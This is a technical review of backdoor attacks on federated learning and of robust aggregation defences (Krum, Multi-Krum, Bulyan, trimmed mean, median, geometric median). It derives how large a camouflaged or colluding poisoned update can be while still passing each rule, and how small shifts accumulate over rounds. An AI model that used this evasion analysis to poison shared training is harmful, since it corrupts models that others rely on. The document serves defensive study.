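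Huang and Yang found another trace by treating an update as a signal and splitting it into waves of different frequencies. They tracked 50 honest and 50 malicious clients for 400 rounds. The stealthy attack's energy was more concentrated in the middle frequencies than a traditional attack's. They argue that an attacker who copies honest updates at low frequencies and avoids conspicuous high ones can use only the middle frequencies. The transformation preserves every length, distance and angle, so a rule that compares only those would not benefit from it. The finding warrants caution partly because the frequencies depend on the order in which the software lists the weights, which has no natural meaning for much of a network.

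### Small shifts over many rounds

A shift too small to detect in one round may also be too small to plant a backdoor in one round, but the attacker can repeat it. In the earlier example with 20 clients, four of them malicious, suppose the server averages all the updates. The four backdoor parts of 0.3 move the average by 0.06 in the same direction every round. The clients' own deviations mostly cancel, leaving a random vector of length about 0.22.

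In one round, the backdoor shift is therefore about a quarter as long as the random part. But random vectors also partly cancel over time, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the backdoor shifts add up in full. The two sums are equal in length after about 14 rounds. After 100 rounds, the backdoor has moved the model by 6.0 and the random parts by 2.2. This assumes that the clients' own deviations are unrelated from round to round and that honest clients don't push the model back, which is roughly true along the flat directions described earlier.

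Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that this is a general weakness of rules without memory. Such a rule uses only the current round and ignores which client sent which vector. Krum, trimmed mean and the median are all of this type. For any training method that relies on one, there is a problem on which the final loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least the order of

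$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\delta$ is the fraction of malicious clients, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of an honest client's gradient and $\mu$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves. A flatter loss allows a larger error, and more rounds don't remove it.

In the earlier example, two of ten clients send 1 in some coordinate and the rest send 0. If this happens in every round, the pair sending 1 will usually change each time if the cause is honest noise, but will stay the same if the two are attackers. An aggregation rule that ignores past rounds gives the same output in both cases. A server that kept records would notice the repeated pair quickly, since there are 45 possible pairs and the chance that noise picks the same one five rounds in a row is about one in four million.

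Karimireddy and colleagues address this with momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. Suppose each new average gives 90% of the weight to the previous one. If the honest deviation of 1.0 is independent from round to round, it shrinks to about 0.23, while the constant backdoor part remains 0.3. The poisoned update then deviates by 0.38, about 65% more than an honest one, compared with 4% more without momentum.

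Momentum, which averages each phone's updates over time, works less well in federated learning. If someone mostly photographs dogs, their phone's updates deviate in the same way every time, so averaging doesn't remove the deviation. Many phones also take part too rarely to build up a useful average. Karimireddy and colleagues' proof that momentum protects training concerns the loss on ordinary data, so it doesn't extend to triggered images. They call backdoors "orthogonal" to the attacks they study, although small shifts add up in the same way in both.

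The attacker is also limited because only clients that the server picks can contribute. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, criticise experiments that guarantee a fixed number of attackers in every round. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker needs to control about 70 clients to be 99% sure that at least four of them are picked in a given round.

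The rates of malicious clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for very large systems give attackers even fewer chances to submit poisoned updates. If a server picks 100 clients per round and 0.1% of all clients are malicious, a poisoned update arrives about once in ten rounds. At 0.01%, one arrives about once in a hundred rounds, and honest training has the rounds in between to undo the shift. Chen and colleagues found that several attacks that looked strong in idealised tests lost their effect or noticeably harmed accuracy under practical conditions.

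In Lian and colleagues' experiments with FedAvg, adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every run, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 points depending on the setting. In one setting, a single attacker who sent four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers. That test used enlarged updates, so it is weak evidence about camouflaged ones, but it suggests that a defender should count poisoned updates over the whole of training, not just attackers per round.

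### Triggers that exploit the clean model

So far the trigger has been arbitrary, and the model has had to learn from poisoned updates that a white square means "bird". An attacker can instead search for a pattern that already pushes the model towards the chosen label. Image classifiers are vulnerable to such patterns even when nobody has tampered with their training. Researchers call a single pattern that misleads a classifier on many images a universal adversarial perturbation. Every client receives the current model, so a malicious client can use it to optimise such a pattern.

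Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers reached attack success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had begun poisoning. An arbitrary patch on a clean model would score about 10% at most. Because no poisoned update caused this early success, a filter that rejected every poisoned update and kept every honest one could still leave a success rate of around 60%. Without a measurement taken before the attack, a rate of 60% under some aggregation rule could therefore mean either that the rule failed or that it worked perfectly.

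Optimised triggers can also make poisoned updates easier to hide, because the model already responds to the pattern and needs to change less to learn the backdoor. Huang and Yang describe an attack that goes further by choosing the trigger so that learning it changes the weights in nearly the same direction as learning the ordinary task. The trigger's visibility still doesn't matter to the server, but the choice of pattern affects how much the update has to change the model.

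The effect varies with the data and the set-up. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers were less effective on small greyscale images of handwritten characters, which they attribute to the limited room for finding a suitable pattern. They also found that an error in the published code for one such attack, A3FL, allowed triggered images to contain pixel values that no valid input could have. Correcting the error made the attack considerably weaker.

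## Krum and Multi-Krum, which keep the updates with the closest neighbours

Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, was the first aggregation rule with a proof of Byzantine resilience, and it is still a standard test for new attacks. Eight of the attack papers that *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reviews include Krum in their experiments, more than any other defence.

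Krum scores an update only by its distances to other updates, and a camouflaged update's distances are nearly ordinary. The size of the shift that can pass depends on which distances the server adds up.

### The score

The server first assumes that at most $f$ of the round's $n$ clients are malicious. For each client, it computes the squared distance from that client's update to every other update and adds up the $n-f-2$ smallest:

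$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of the $n-f-2$ clients whose updates lie closest to client $i$'s. Krum applies the single update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

With ten clients and $f=2$, the server scores each update by adding the six smallest of its squared distances to the nine others. An honest update's six nearest neighbours can all be honest, because there are seven other honest updates. A malicious update has only one other malicious update to count as a neighbour, so at least five of its six neighbours are honest, and it gets a low score only if it lies close to them.

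Krum ignores the largest distances because two colluding clients can defeat a rule that counts every distance. Suppose eight honest clients send 0 for some weight, one malicious client sends 1,000 and the other sends 111. A rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others would choose 111.

| Value sent | Sum over all nine others | Sum over the six nearest |
|---|---|---|
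| 0 (each honest client) | 1,012,321 | 0 |
| 111 | 888,889 | 73,926 |
| 1,000 | 8,790,321 | 5,790,321 |

Krum picks 0, but if the server added all nine distances, it would pick 111, which is a compromise between the honest values and the extreme one.

Blanchard and colleagues also considered checking every group of $n-f$ updates and keeping the most compact one. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, there are about $5\times10^{20}$ such groups. Krum computes one distance per pair of clients, or 4,950 in total.

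Multi-Krum averages the $m$ best updates instead of keeping one. In the original version, the server picks the update with the lowest score, removes it, scores the rest again and repeats until it has picked $m$ updates. The proof covers this procedure when $n-m > 2f+2$ and $n$ is large enough, so with 20 clients and $f=4$, $m$ can be at most nine. Most people now use a version that scores the updates once and averages the $m$ with the lowest scores. A common choice is $m=n-f$, or 16 of the 20, which drops only the $f$ updates with the highest scores.

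### How far an update can stray and still win

Suppose that honest updates scatter independently around a common average $\mu$, with standard deviation $s$ in each of the $d$ coordinates. The difference between two honest updates contains the noise of both, so its variance is $2s^2$ per coordinate and the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|^2 = 2ds^2 .$$

Now take an update that equals $\mu+v$ exactly, with no scatter of its own. Its difference from an honest update contains only one client's noise, plus the shift:

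$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu+v-\Delta_j\|^2 = ds^2+\|v\|^2 .$$

With six honest neighbours, an honest update scores about $12ds^2$ and the shifted one about $6ds^2+6\|v\|^2$. The shifted update therefore has the lower score whenever

$$\|v\| < s\sqrt{d} .$$

The right-hand side is the typical distance of an honest update from the average. So an update without noise can be as far from the average as honest updates are, in any direction, and still get a better Krum score than they do.

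Krum works well against a lone outlier beyond that distance. An update shifted by ten times the honest deviation scores about $606ds^2$, compared with $12ds^2$ for an honest one, so Krum will not select it, and Multi-Krum drops it if $f$ is large enough. Model replacement with a greatly enlarged update is an attack of this kind.

The calculation assumes IID data, so that all honest updates share one average. It doesn't require equal scatter in every coordinate; if the variances differ, their sum replaces $ds^2$. The squared distances must also stay close to their expected values. With independent normal noise in 11 million coordinates, they vary by only about 0.04%. In a real network, a few directions may account for much of the scatter. The distances then vary more, and the best honest score falls further below the average honest score, which leaves less room for a shifted update.

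The strongest assumption is that the shifted update has no scatter of its own. If its scatter is $a$ times the honest scatter, the condition becomes

$$\|v\| < \sqrt{1-a^2}\; s\sqrt{d} .$$

At $a=1$ the limit is zero, so a poisoned update scores worse than an honest one on average. At $a=0.95$ the limit is already 0.31 times the honest deviation. The poisoned update in the last section's example had a backdoor part of 0.3 and an own deviation of 0.95, so it would get a better score than a typical honest update. A 5% difference in scatter is unremarkable, because a client whose gradient averages over 11% more images has about 5% less noise. Under Multi-Krum, a poisoned update doesn't need the lowest score, only one that isn't among the $f$ highest.

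### Why short updates do well

A client that sends all zeros has $v=-\mu$. By the same calculation, it scores better than the honest clients whenever the average honest update is shorter than the honest scatter. Blanchard and colleagues have the server substitute a zero vector for any client that doesn't respond, so late in training Krum could select a crashed machine's zero vector and leave the model unchanged for that round.

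The squared distance between two updates is the sum of their squared lengths minus a term that depends on the cosine between them. That term is close to zero when the updates are roughly perpendicular to one another, as they are when $\mu$ is small and the noise is independent. Ranking the updates by score is then nearly the same as ranking them by length, so Krum selects the shortest update, and Multi-Krum with $m=n-f$ drops the $f$ longest.

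Length is a poor test for the 3DFed updates that Wan and colleagues measured, which were no longer than the honest ones and sometimes shorter. If honest updates were exactly perpendicular to one another, a cosine of about −0.08 with them would raise the 3DFed updates' Krum scores as much as 8% of extra length would. But the honest updates in that experiment weren't all perpendicular, and a pair with a cosine of 0.77 lowers each other's scores considerably, so length only partly determines the scores when clients' data differ.

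Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found in practice that Krum tends to select models close to the current shared model as training converges. In their word-prediction test with 1,000 participants in one round, honest updates were widely scattered, and Krum was likely to select the update of an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of the participants. The test used text rather than images, but the geometry doesn't depend on the data type.

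A poisoned update also has more effect when Krum selects it than when FedAvg averages it, because Krum doesn't dilute it with other updates. In the earlier example, four poisoned updates out of 20, each with a backdoor part of 0.3, shift the FedAvg result by 0.06. If Krum selects one of them, the shift is the full 0.3, five times as much. If Multi-Krum averages 16 updates, including all four poisoned ones, the shift is 0.075, still more than with no defence. Fenaux and colleagues needed only one malicious client in 20 to break Krum, though their attacker could see the honest updates.

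Krum can also weaken privacy. It selects one client's model as the new shared model, which every client in the next round receives. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that others may be able to partly reconstruct that client's training data from it.

### The room grows with the number of weights

The limit $s\sqrt d$ applies to the length of the whole shift. Krum sums the squared differences over all coordinates, so the way the shift is distributed among them does not affect the score. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so $\sqrt d$ is about 3,300. Shifting a single weight by 3,300 standard deviations adds as much to the score as shifting every weight by one standard deviation.

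El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, identified this square-root-of-$d$ leeway in Krum and similar rules. They were concerned with attackers who use it to steer training towards a useless model. The proof of convergence doesn't rule this out, because a model can converge to a poor stationary point. A large change to one weight would probably not be enough to plant a backdoor, but the leeway also allows large changes to a small group of weights or a few layers, where some attacks put the backdoor.

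### Several updates that agree

Malicious clients can also lower each other's scores. If all $f$ of them send the same vector, each has $f-1$ neighbours at distance zero, and only the remaining $n-2f-1$ neighbours are honest. Under the assumptions above, each copy scores

$$(n-2f-1)\,(ds^2+\|v\|^2),$$

against $2(n-f-2)\,ds^2$ for an honest update. The copies win whenever

$$\|v\| < s\sqrt d\;\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{n-2f-1}} .$$

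With ten clients and two copies, the limit rises from 1 to 1.18 times the honest deviation. When honest updates average close to zero, Krum can therefore select an update longer than any honest one. The next table gives the limit for 20 clients when the server sets $f$ to the true number of malicious clients.

| Malicious clients | Neighbours counted | Largest shift that wins, in honest deviations |
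|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 10 | 2.38 |

As $f$ rises, the shift grows slowly at first and then quickly, because Krum counts fewer neighbours and the copies make up a larger share of them. When $n$ is odd, the largest $f$ that Krum permits satisfies $n=2f+3$, and the square root in the formula then equals $\sqrt f$. This matches the extra factor of $\sqrt f$ that El Mhamdi and colleagues found when malicious clients submit identical vectors.

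Other defences can easily detect near-identical updates. FoolsGold, for example, reduces the weight of clients whose updates point in similar directions. Fenaux and colleagues describe a combined defence in which FoolsGold handles colluding clients and Krum handles a single attacker. The 3DFed updates would get past FoolsGold, since they resembled each other no more than they resembled honest updates. They would also lower each other's Krum scores less, but with a small enough shift Krum can select them anyway.

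### The condition behind the proof

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum is $(\alpha,f)$-Byzantine resilient if $2f+2<n$ and

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt d\,\sigma < \|g\|, \qquad \eta(n,f)=\sqrt{2h+\frac{2f\,\big(h-2+f(h-1)\big)}{h-f-2}}, \qquad h=n-f .$$

Here $g$ is the true gradient and $\sqrt d\,\sigma$ is the typical length of one client's noise, written $s\sqrt d$ above. For $n=20$ and $f=4$, there are $h=16$ honest clients and the constant is $\sqrt{2h+592/10}=\sqrt{91.2}\approx 9.55$. The true gradient must therefore be more than 9.55 times as long as the typical noise in a single client's estimate of it. The constant is 6 for $n=10$ and $f=2$, and 28.4 for $n=20$ and $f=8$.

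Even then, the guarantee is modest. The angle $\alpha$ satisfies $\sin\alpha = \eta\sqrt d\,\sigma/\|g\|$, so with 20 clients and $f=4$, for $\alpha$ to be 30 degrees the gradient must be about 19 times as long as the noise, $\sqrt d\,\sigma$.

Clients can reduce the noise by using more images per gradient, but the noise falls only with the square root of the number of images. If the noise has the same norm as the gradient at 50 images, each client would need more than 4,560 images per gradient to meet the condition for $n=20$ and $f=4$. When experimenters split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 100 clients, each client has 500.

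The condition fails late in training, when the gradient is small, which is bad timing for a backdoor defence. In word prediction, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest training quickly erased backdoors planted in early rounds, while those planted near convergence tended to last.

Krum may still work when this condition isn't met. The proof uses loose inequalities, and the constant for 20 clients is 6.3 even with no malicious clients. The zero-update problem, for instance, appears only when the gradient is shorter than the noise. When the gradient is between one and 9.55 times as long as the noise, Krum may work well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

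Later work replaced the condition with bounds that hold at any noise level. In the $(f,\kappa)$ framework, which limits the distance from the honest average, Allouah and colleagues proved that a slightly modified Krum has

$$\kappa = 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right),$$

which is 8 for $n=20$ and $f=4$. Bareilles and colleagues lowered this to 7.8 and showed that the true coefficient is at least 1.3. In honest spreads, the largest distance that Krum can be forced to move from the honest average is therefore between 1.13 and 2.79, compared with 0.58 for the best conceivable rule. The 1.24 in the table above falls inside this range.

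The lower figure comes from a split among the honest clients. Suppose nine of them send 1 for some weight, seven send 0, and the four malicious clients also send 0. Each 0 has ten identical neighbours, and its score also includes the distances to four 1s, for a total of 4. Each 1 has eight identical neighbours, and its score also includes the distances to six 0s, for a total of 6. Krum outputs 0, although most honest clients sent 1 and the honest average is 0.56. The malicious clients changed the result by sending the same value as the honest minority.

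Averaging updates improves the bound. For Multi-Krum with $m=16$, the maximum distance lies between 1.15 and 2.10 spreads. But by Bareilles and colleagues' formula, the upper bound for 20 clients and $f=4$ starts falling only when Multi-Krum averages at least ten updates. They cite four papers, including the original Krum paper, whose experiments found Multi-Krum more robust and faster than Krum.

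Bareilles and colleagues present their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, which is true under their definition of robustness. Weaker or different guarantees came earlier. The *Supplementary proofs* for AggregaThor, a system for distributed training, established weak Byzantine resilience, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* proved a bound for a modified Multi-Krum.

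### Guessing the number of attackers

The server must set Krum's $f$, the number of malicious clients to tolerate, without knowing how many there are. The original rule requires $2f+2<n$, so $f$ can be at most 8 with 20 clients. The modified version in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* ignores one fewer distant update and allows any $f$ below $n/2$, so up to 9.

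Setting $f$ too low can remove the protection against outliers. With 20 clients and $f=4$, each update's score ignores its five farthest neighbours. If seven clients are malicious, six could send updates at a very distant point, so that every honest score includes at least one of them. The seventh could then win from a position part of the way there, as 111 did when the rule counted all nine distances. Moving the distant point further out also moves the winning position further out, so the shift has no upper limit. This doesn't work with five or six malicious clients, because honest updates can still ignore all the distant ones.

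Underestimating $f$ can also force Multi-Krum to include poisoned updates in its average. For example, a server might receive 20 updates, set $f=4$ and average 16 of them. If six clients are malicious, only 14 updates are honest, so the average must include at least two poisoned ones, however well the scores separate the groups.

Setting $f$ too high also causes problems. Suppose four of 20 clients are malicious and the server sets $f=8$. Krum then counts ten neighbours instead of the 14 it would count with $f=4$, and it can select one of the four malicious copies at a shift of up to 1.36 honest deviations, compared with 1.24 before. Multi-Krum with $m=n-f$ drops eight updates, at least four of them honest. In a round without attackers it still drops $f$ honest updates, so its false positive rate is $f/n$.

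Because the server selects clients at random, any fixed estimate of the number of malicious clients in a round will sometimes be wrong. In Dao and colleagues' set-up, the server picks ten clients from 100, of which ten are malicious, so a round contains one malicious client on average. Setting $f=2$ allows for twice that number, but about 6% of rounds contain three or more. Over several hundred rounds, Multi-Krum with $m=8$ must therefore include at least one poisoned update in its average dozens of times. A higher $f$ reduces the number of such rounds but discards more honest updates in all the others.

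Published results for Krum and Multi-Krum are hard to interpret without both $f$, the number of Byzantine clients the rule assumes, and $m$, the number of updates it averages. *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum*, from the open-source federated learning toolkit Blades, requires the user to supply $f$ but averages only one update by default, which makes its "Multi-Krum" plain Krum. Results also depend on whether the experimenter set $f$ to the true number of attackers, which a real server wouldn't know.

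### What Bulyan adds

El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan to close the square-root-of-$d$ leeway. The server first runs Krum, or a similar rule, repeatedly to select a set of updates. Then, for each weight, it averages only the selected updates' values that are closest to their median. In the version that *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) analyses, the first step selects $n-2f-2$ updates and the second averages $n-4f-2$ values per weight. With 20 clients and $f=4$, the server selects ten updates and averages two values per weight.

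Bulyan's second step stops an attacker from concentrating the whole shift in a few weights. A poisoned value 3,300 standard deviations from the others cannot be close to the median, even if Krum accepted the update that contains it. Bulyan limits the shift in any one weight to about the spread of honest values for that weight, while Krum's limit is $\sqrt d$ times as large. This should help against backdoors that change a small group of weights by conspicuous amounts.

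Bulyan requires $n\ge 4f+3$, so 20 clients can include at most four malicious ones, half as many as Krum allows, and ten clients can include only one. Bulyan also relies on the same noise condition as Krum. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives the same constant for both (9.55 in the 20-client example), so their theoretical guarantees lapse at the same stage of training. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan on CIFAR-10 and found that, with larger batches, training converged as if the server had used only honest gradients. They measured ordinary accuracy and did not test backdoors.

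A limit per weight does little against a shift spread over many weights. If each of 11 million weights can move by about $s$, the total shift can still have length about $s\sqrt d$, the same as under Krum. A backdoor part 0.3 times as long as the honest deviation, spread evenly over the weights, shifts each one by only 0.3 standard deviations, well inside the honest range. If two of Bulyan's ten selected updates are poisoned this way, the median in each coordinate moves by about 0.06 standard deviations, the same shift plain averaging would produce. Two in ten is also the poisoned share among all 20 clients.

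## Trimmed mean and median, which cut extreme values coordinate by coordinate

Bulyan's second step works on one weight at a time, and a server can use the same idea without running Krum first. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules of this kind. For each weight, the server sorts the values that the clients sent. The coordinate-wise median is the middle value, or the average of the middle two if the number of clients is even. The trimmed mean discards the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest values and averages the rest:

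$$\text{TM}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f}x_{(i)},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. With 20 clients and $f=4$, the server averages the middle twelve values for each weight. Discarding as many as possible leaves only the median.

If at most $f$ clients are malicious and the server discards at least the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values for each weight, every poisoned value that survives lies between the smallest and largest honest values. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) bases its proof on this fact. If a poisoned value above all the honest ones survived, the discarded values above it would also be poisoned, so there would be at least $f+1$ malicious clients. An attacker therefore can't change a single weight by 3,300 standard deviations, as it can under Krum. But a camouflaged update doesn't need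 values outside the honest range.

### One coordinate, worked through

Suppose ten clients send values for one weight. Eight are honest and send −0.8, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, which average to zero. The other two are malicious and both send 0.4.

The plain mean is 0.8/10 = 0.08. With $f=2$, the trimmed mean discards −0.8, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, all of them honest, and keeps both poisoned values because they are in the middle. The discarded values cancel out, so the sum is still 0.8, but the server now divides it by six instead of ten and gets 0.133, which moves the weight further towards the poisoned values than the plain mean would.

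| Rule | Both poisoned values are 0.4 | Both poisoned values are 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.08 | 2.00 |
| Trimmed mean, $f=2$ | 0.133 | 0.217 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the malicious clients send 10 instead, the trimmed mean discards both values. The result is still 0.217 rather than zero, because the server also discards the two lowest honest values, which would have balanced 0.5 and 0.8. Two malicious clients can't push the trimmed mean any higher in this example. If they sent 1,000, it would still be 0.217, while the plain mean would be 200. Trimming does worse than averaging here for any pair of equal poisoned values between 0 and about 1.08, which is slightly beyond the largest honest value.

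The extra movement depends on the two malicious clients sending the same number. If poisoned values scatter as widely as honest ones around a slightly shifted centre, some of them fall into the discarded ends. For normally distributed values and a small shift, this loss cancels the extra movement, and the trimmed mean and the median both move about as far as the plain mean.

Setting $f$ too low removes the protection against large values. If the server discards only one value at each end in the example, one of the two 10s remains and the result is 1.35. A larger poisoned value would move the result further, without limit. Yin and colleagues point out that the median needs no such setting. With ten clients per round, it stays within the range of the honest values as long as no more than four clients are malicious.

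How far an attacker can push a weight depends on how much the honest values for that weight differ. If the honest clients all leave a weight almost unchanged, even a modest poisoned change is an outlier and the server discards it. The attacker has more room when the honest values are large but cancel out, as in the example. Non-IID data produce many such weights, because the dog photographer's update raises a weight that the car photographer's update lowers. The attacker also has more room along flat directions of the loss.

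### The error rates and what they assume

Yin and colleagues study $n$ clients that each hold $q$ training examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution. Every honest client sends the exact gradient on its own examples in every round. A fraction $\delta$ of the clients is malicious, and those clients may know everything and collude. The error is the distance between the final weights and the best possible weights, for a loss shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of weights, the rates are

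$$\text{median:}\;\; \frac{\delta}{\sqrt q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nq}}+\frac1q, \qquad\qquad \text{trimmed mean:}\;\; \frac{\delta}{\sqrt q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nq}} .$$

One client's gradient has a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt q$. Averaging over all $n$ clients reduces this to $1/\sqrt{nq}$, and a share $\alpha$ of malicious clients adds a bias of order $\alpha/\sqrt q$. Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than the sum of these two terms. With CIFAR-10 split among 100 clients, each client has $q = 500$ images. If 10% of the clients are malicious, both terms are about 0.0045, so the attackers add about as much error as the limited number of images does.

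The median's extra term, $1/q$, comes from skewed data. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a distribution with a long upper tail whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is 1.26. Taking the median of more clients doesn't remove this difference. But when each client averages over more examples, the values sent are less skewed, so the term shrinks as $q$ grows and is 0.002 at 500 examples.

The trimmed mean avoids this term but needs a stronger assumption. Yin and colleagues require each coordinate of the gradient to have thin tails, meaning that very large values are exponentially rare, while for the median they only limit the variance and skewness. The server must also trim a fraction $\beta \ge \delta$ from each end, which makes the first term of the trimmed mean's rate $\beta/\sqrt q$. Overestimating the number of attackers therefore loosens the bound.

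The rates look less reassuring for a neural network. Yin and colleagues also cover non-convex losses, but there the same quantities only limit the size of the gradient at the best point training reaches. Also, $\delta/\sqrt q$ shrinks with more examples only because Yin and colleagues assume that all clients draw from one distribution. If one person photographs dogs and another photographs cars, more photographs won't make their gradients agree.

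One test of the trimmed mean and the median used MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The malicious clients trained on wrong labels, with each digit $y$ replaced by $9-y$, and sent the resulting gradients without enlarging them. For the trimmed mean, the server was given the true share of malicious clients.

| Test accuracy (%) | Averaging, no attack | Averaging | Median | Trimmed mean |
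|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 clients malicious | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network, 1 of 10 clients malicious | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |

Trimmed mean and median both recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the attack was meant to ruin the model. A gradient computed on labels that are all wrong differs greatly from honest gradients in many coordinates at once. The experiment had no trigger and did not measure an attack success rate.

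### Eleven million small shifts

The full theorems also contain the number of weights, $d$. For the trimmed mean, the error bound is proportional to $d$, and for a ResNet-18 a factor of 11 million makes it meaningless. The median's theorem has a milder factor but applies only if

$$\delta+\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(\cdots)}{n(1-\delta)}}+\dots<\frac12 .$$

With 11 million weights, this requires more than 44 million clients even if the logarithm is only 1. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on $d$ may not be optimal.

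Later analyses put the number of weights in different places. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) gives the trimmed mean a guarantee of the $(f,\kappa)$ type, with

$$\kappa=6r(1+r),\qquad r=\frac{f}{n-2f},$$

which contains no $d$. For 20 clients and $f=4$, $r$ is one third and $\kappa$ is 2.67, so the output lies within 1.63 honest spreads of the honest average. That is a tighter guarantee than the 2.79 spreads for Krum, though the best conceivable rule would achieve 0.58.

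In contrast, *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) gives the median a constant of $2\sqrt d\,(1+f/(n-2f))$, or about 8,800 for the same 20 clients and a ResNet-18. It measures the error against the average distance of honest updates from their mean instead of the root-mean-square distance. With 16 honest clients, the two distances differ by at most a factor of four, so the true constant is at most about 11, and the $\sqrt d$ comes from the method of proof.

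The number of weights matters because the spread of honest updates grows with it. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) points out that the trimmed mean's guarantee uses the variance of honest updates summed over all coordinates, while a stronger rule's guarantee uses only the variance in the single most variable direction. If each of the $d$ weights varies independently with the same standard deviation $s$, the square root of the summed variance is $s\sqrt d$, or about $3{,}300s$, while the standard deviation in any single direction is $s$.

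In the earlier example, four of 20 clients send updates with a backdoor part 0.3 times as long as the honest deviation. If that part is spread evenly over the weights, it shifts each poisoned value by $0.3s$ and the trimmed mean by about $0.06s$ in each coordinate. This is too small to notice in a list of 20 numbers, but over 11 million coordinates the shifts in the trimmed mean combine into a vector of length $0.06s\times3{,}300$, or about $200s$.

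The evidence of an attack is that the same four clients send slightly high values in one set of coordinates and slightly low values in another, across millions of coordinates. Sorting can't reveal this pattern because it discards which client sent each value. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) notes that the points the trimmed mean removes in one coordinate have no bearing on those it removes in another. If the server shuffled the clients' names separately for each weight before applying the rule, the output would be the same.

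A method that compares whole updates could in principle use this evidence. If honest noise were independent across 11 million weights, the cosine between two honest clients' deviations would typically be within 0.0003 of zero, while two poisoned updates in the example would have a cosine of 0.08. Real honest updates vary much more, and Wan and colleagues measured cosines from −0.54 to 0.77.

Some statistical estimators exploit such patterns and are, in theory, much more accurate. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the rules under the assumption that honest gradients have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in any direction. The median and trimmed mean can then have an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\delta d}$, while the best estimators achieve $\sigma\sqrt\delta$. However, Karimireddy and colleagues describe the computation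 for such estimators as quadratic in the number of weights, which for a ResNet-18 means over 100 trillion operations per round, and they doubt that the better guarantees carry over to training. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defends the median and trimmed mean because they are simple and fast and perform well when there are few dimensions.

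### Geometric median and median-of-means

The geometric median applies the idea of a median to whole vectors. It is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to the clients' updates,

$$\min_z \sum_{k}\|z-\Delta_k\| .$$

With squared distances, the same formula would give the plain average. In the geometric median, every update pulls on $z$ equally hard, however far away it is, so an update a thousand times too long has no more influence than one ten times too long.

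*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) introduced RFA, a rule in which the server computes an approximate geometric median by repeatedly taking weighted averages, giving more distant points less weight. Each repetition needs only a sum, so RFA works with secure aggregation, though it uses about three times as much communication as FedAvg. It handles bad updates but not fully Byzantine clients, because clients must take part honestly in the repeated averaging. Pillutla and colleagues point out that no rule can handle fully Byzantine clients under secure aggregation without further assumptions.

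If malicious clients hold a share $\theta<1/2$ of the weight, the geometric median stays within

$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}\times\text{the distance of the farthest honest update}$$

from the honest average. At 20% malicious clients the factor is 2.67. One honest client with very unusual data can therefore loosen the guarantee for everyone. A second result, from *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), shows that the geometric median is $(\alpha,f)$-Byzantine resilient under a condition like Krum's. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, the true gradient must be 10.7 times as long as one client's noise, compared with 9.55 times for Krum.

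These are worst cases. If honest noise is instead independent across weights and four malicious clients all send enormous updates in the same direction, each pulls on the geometric median with full strength, and together they move it by about a quarter of an honest deviation. The trimmed mean would move by up to 0.4 honest deviations if the enormous values were spread over every weight. Both do far better than FedAvg, whose shift would have no limit.

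For camouflaged updates, the geometric median is close to a plain average. In the running example, a poisoned update is only 4% farther from the honest average than an honest update is, so it keeps about 97% of an honest client's weight. The backdoor shifts the geometric median by 0.059 honest deviations, compared with 0.060 under FedAvg.

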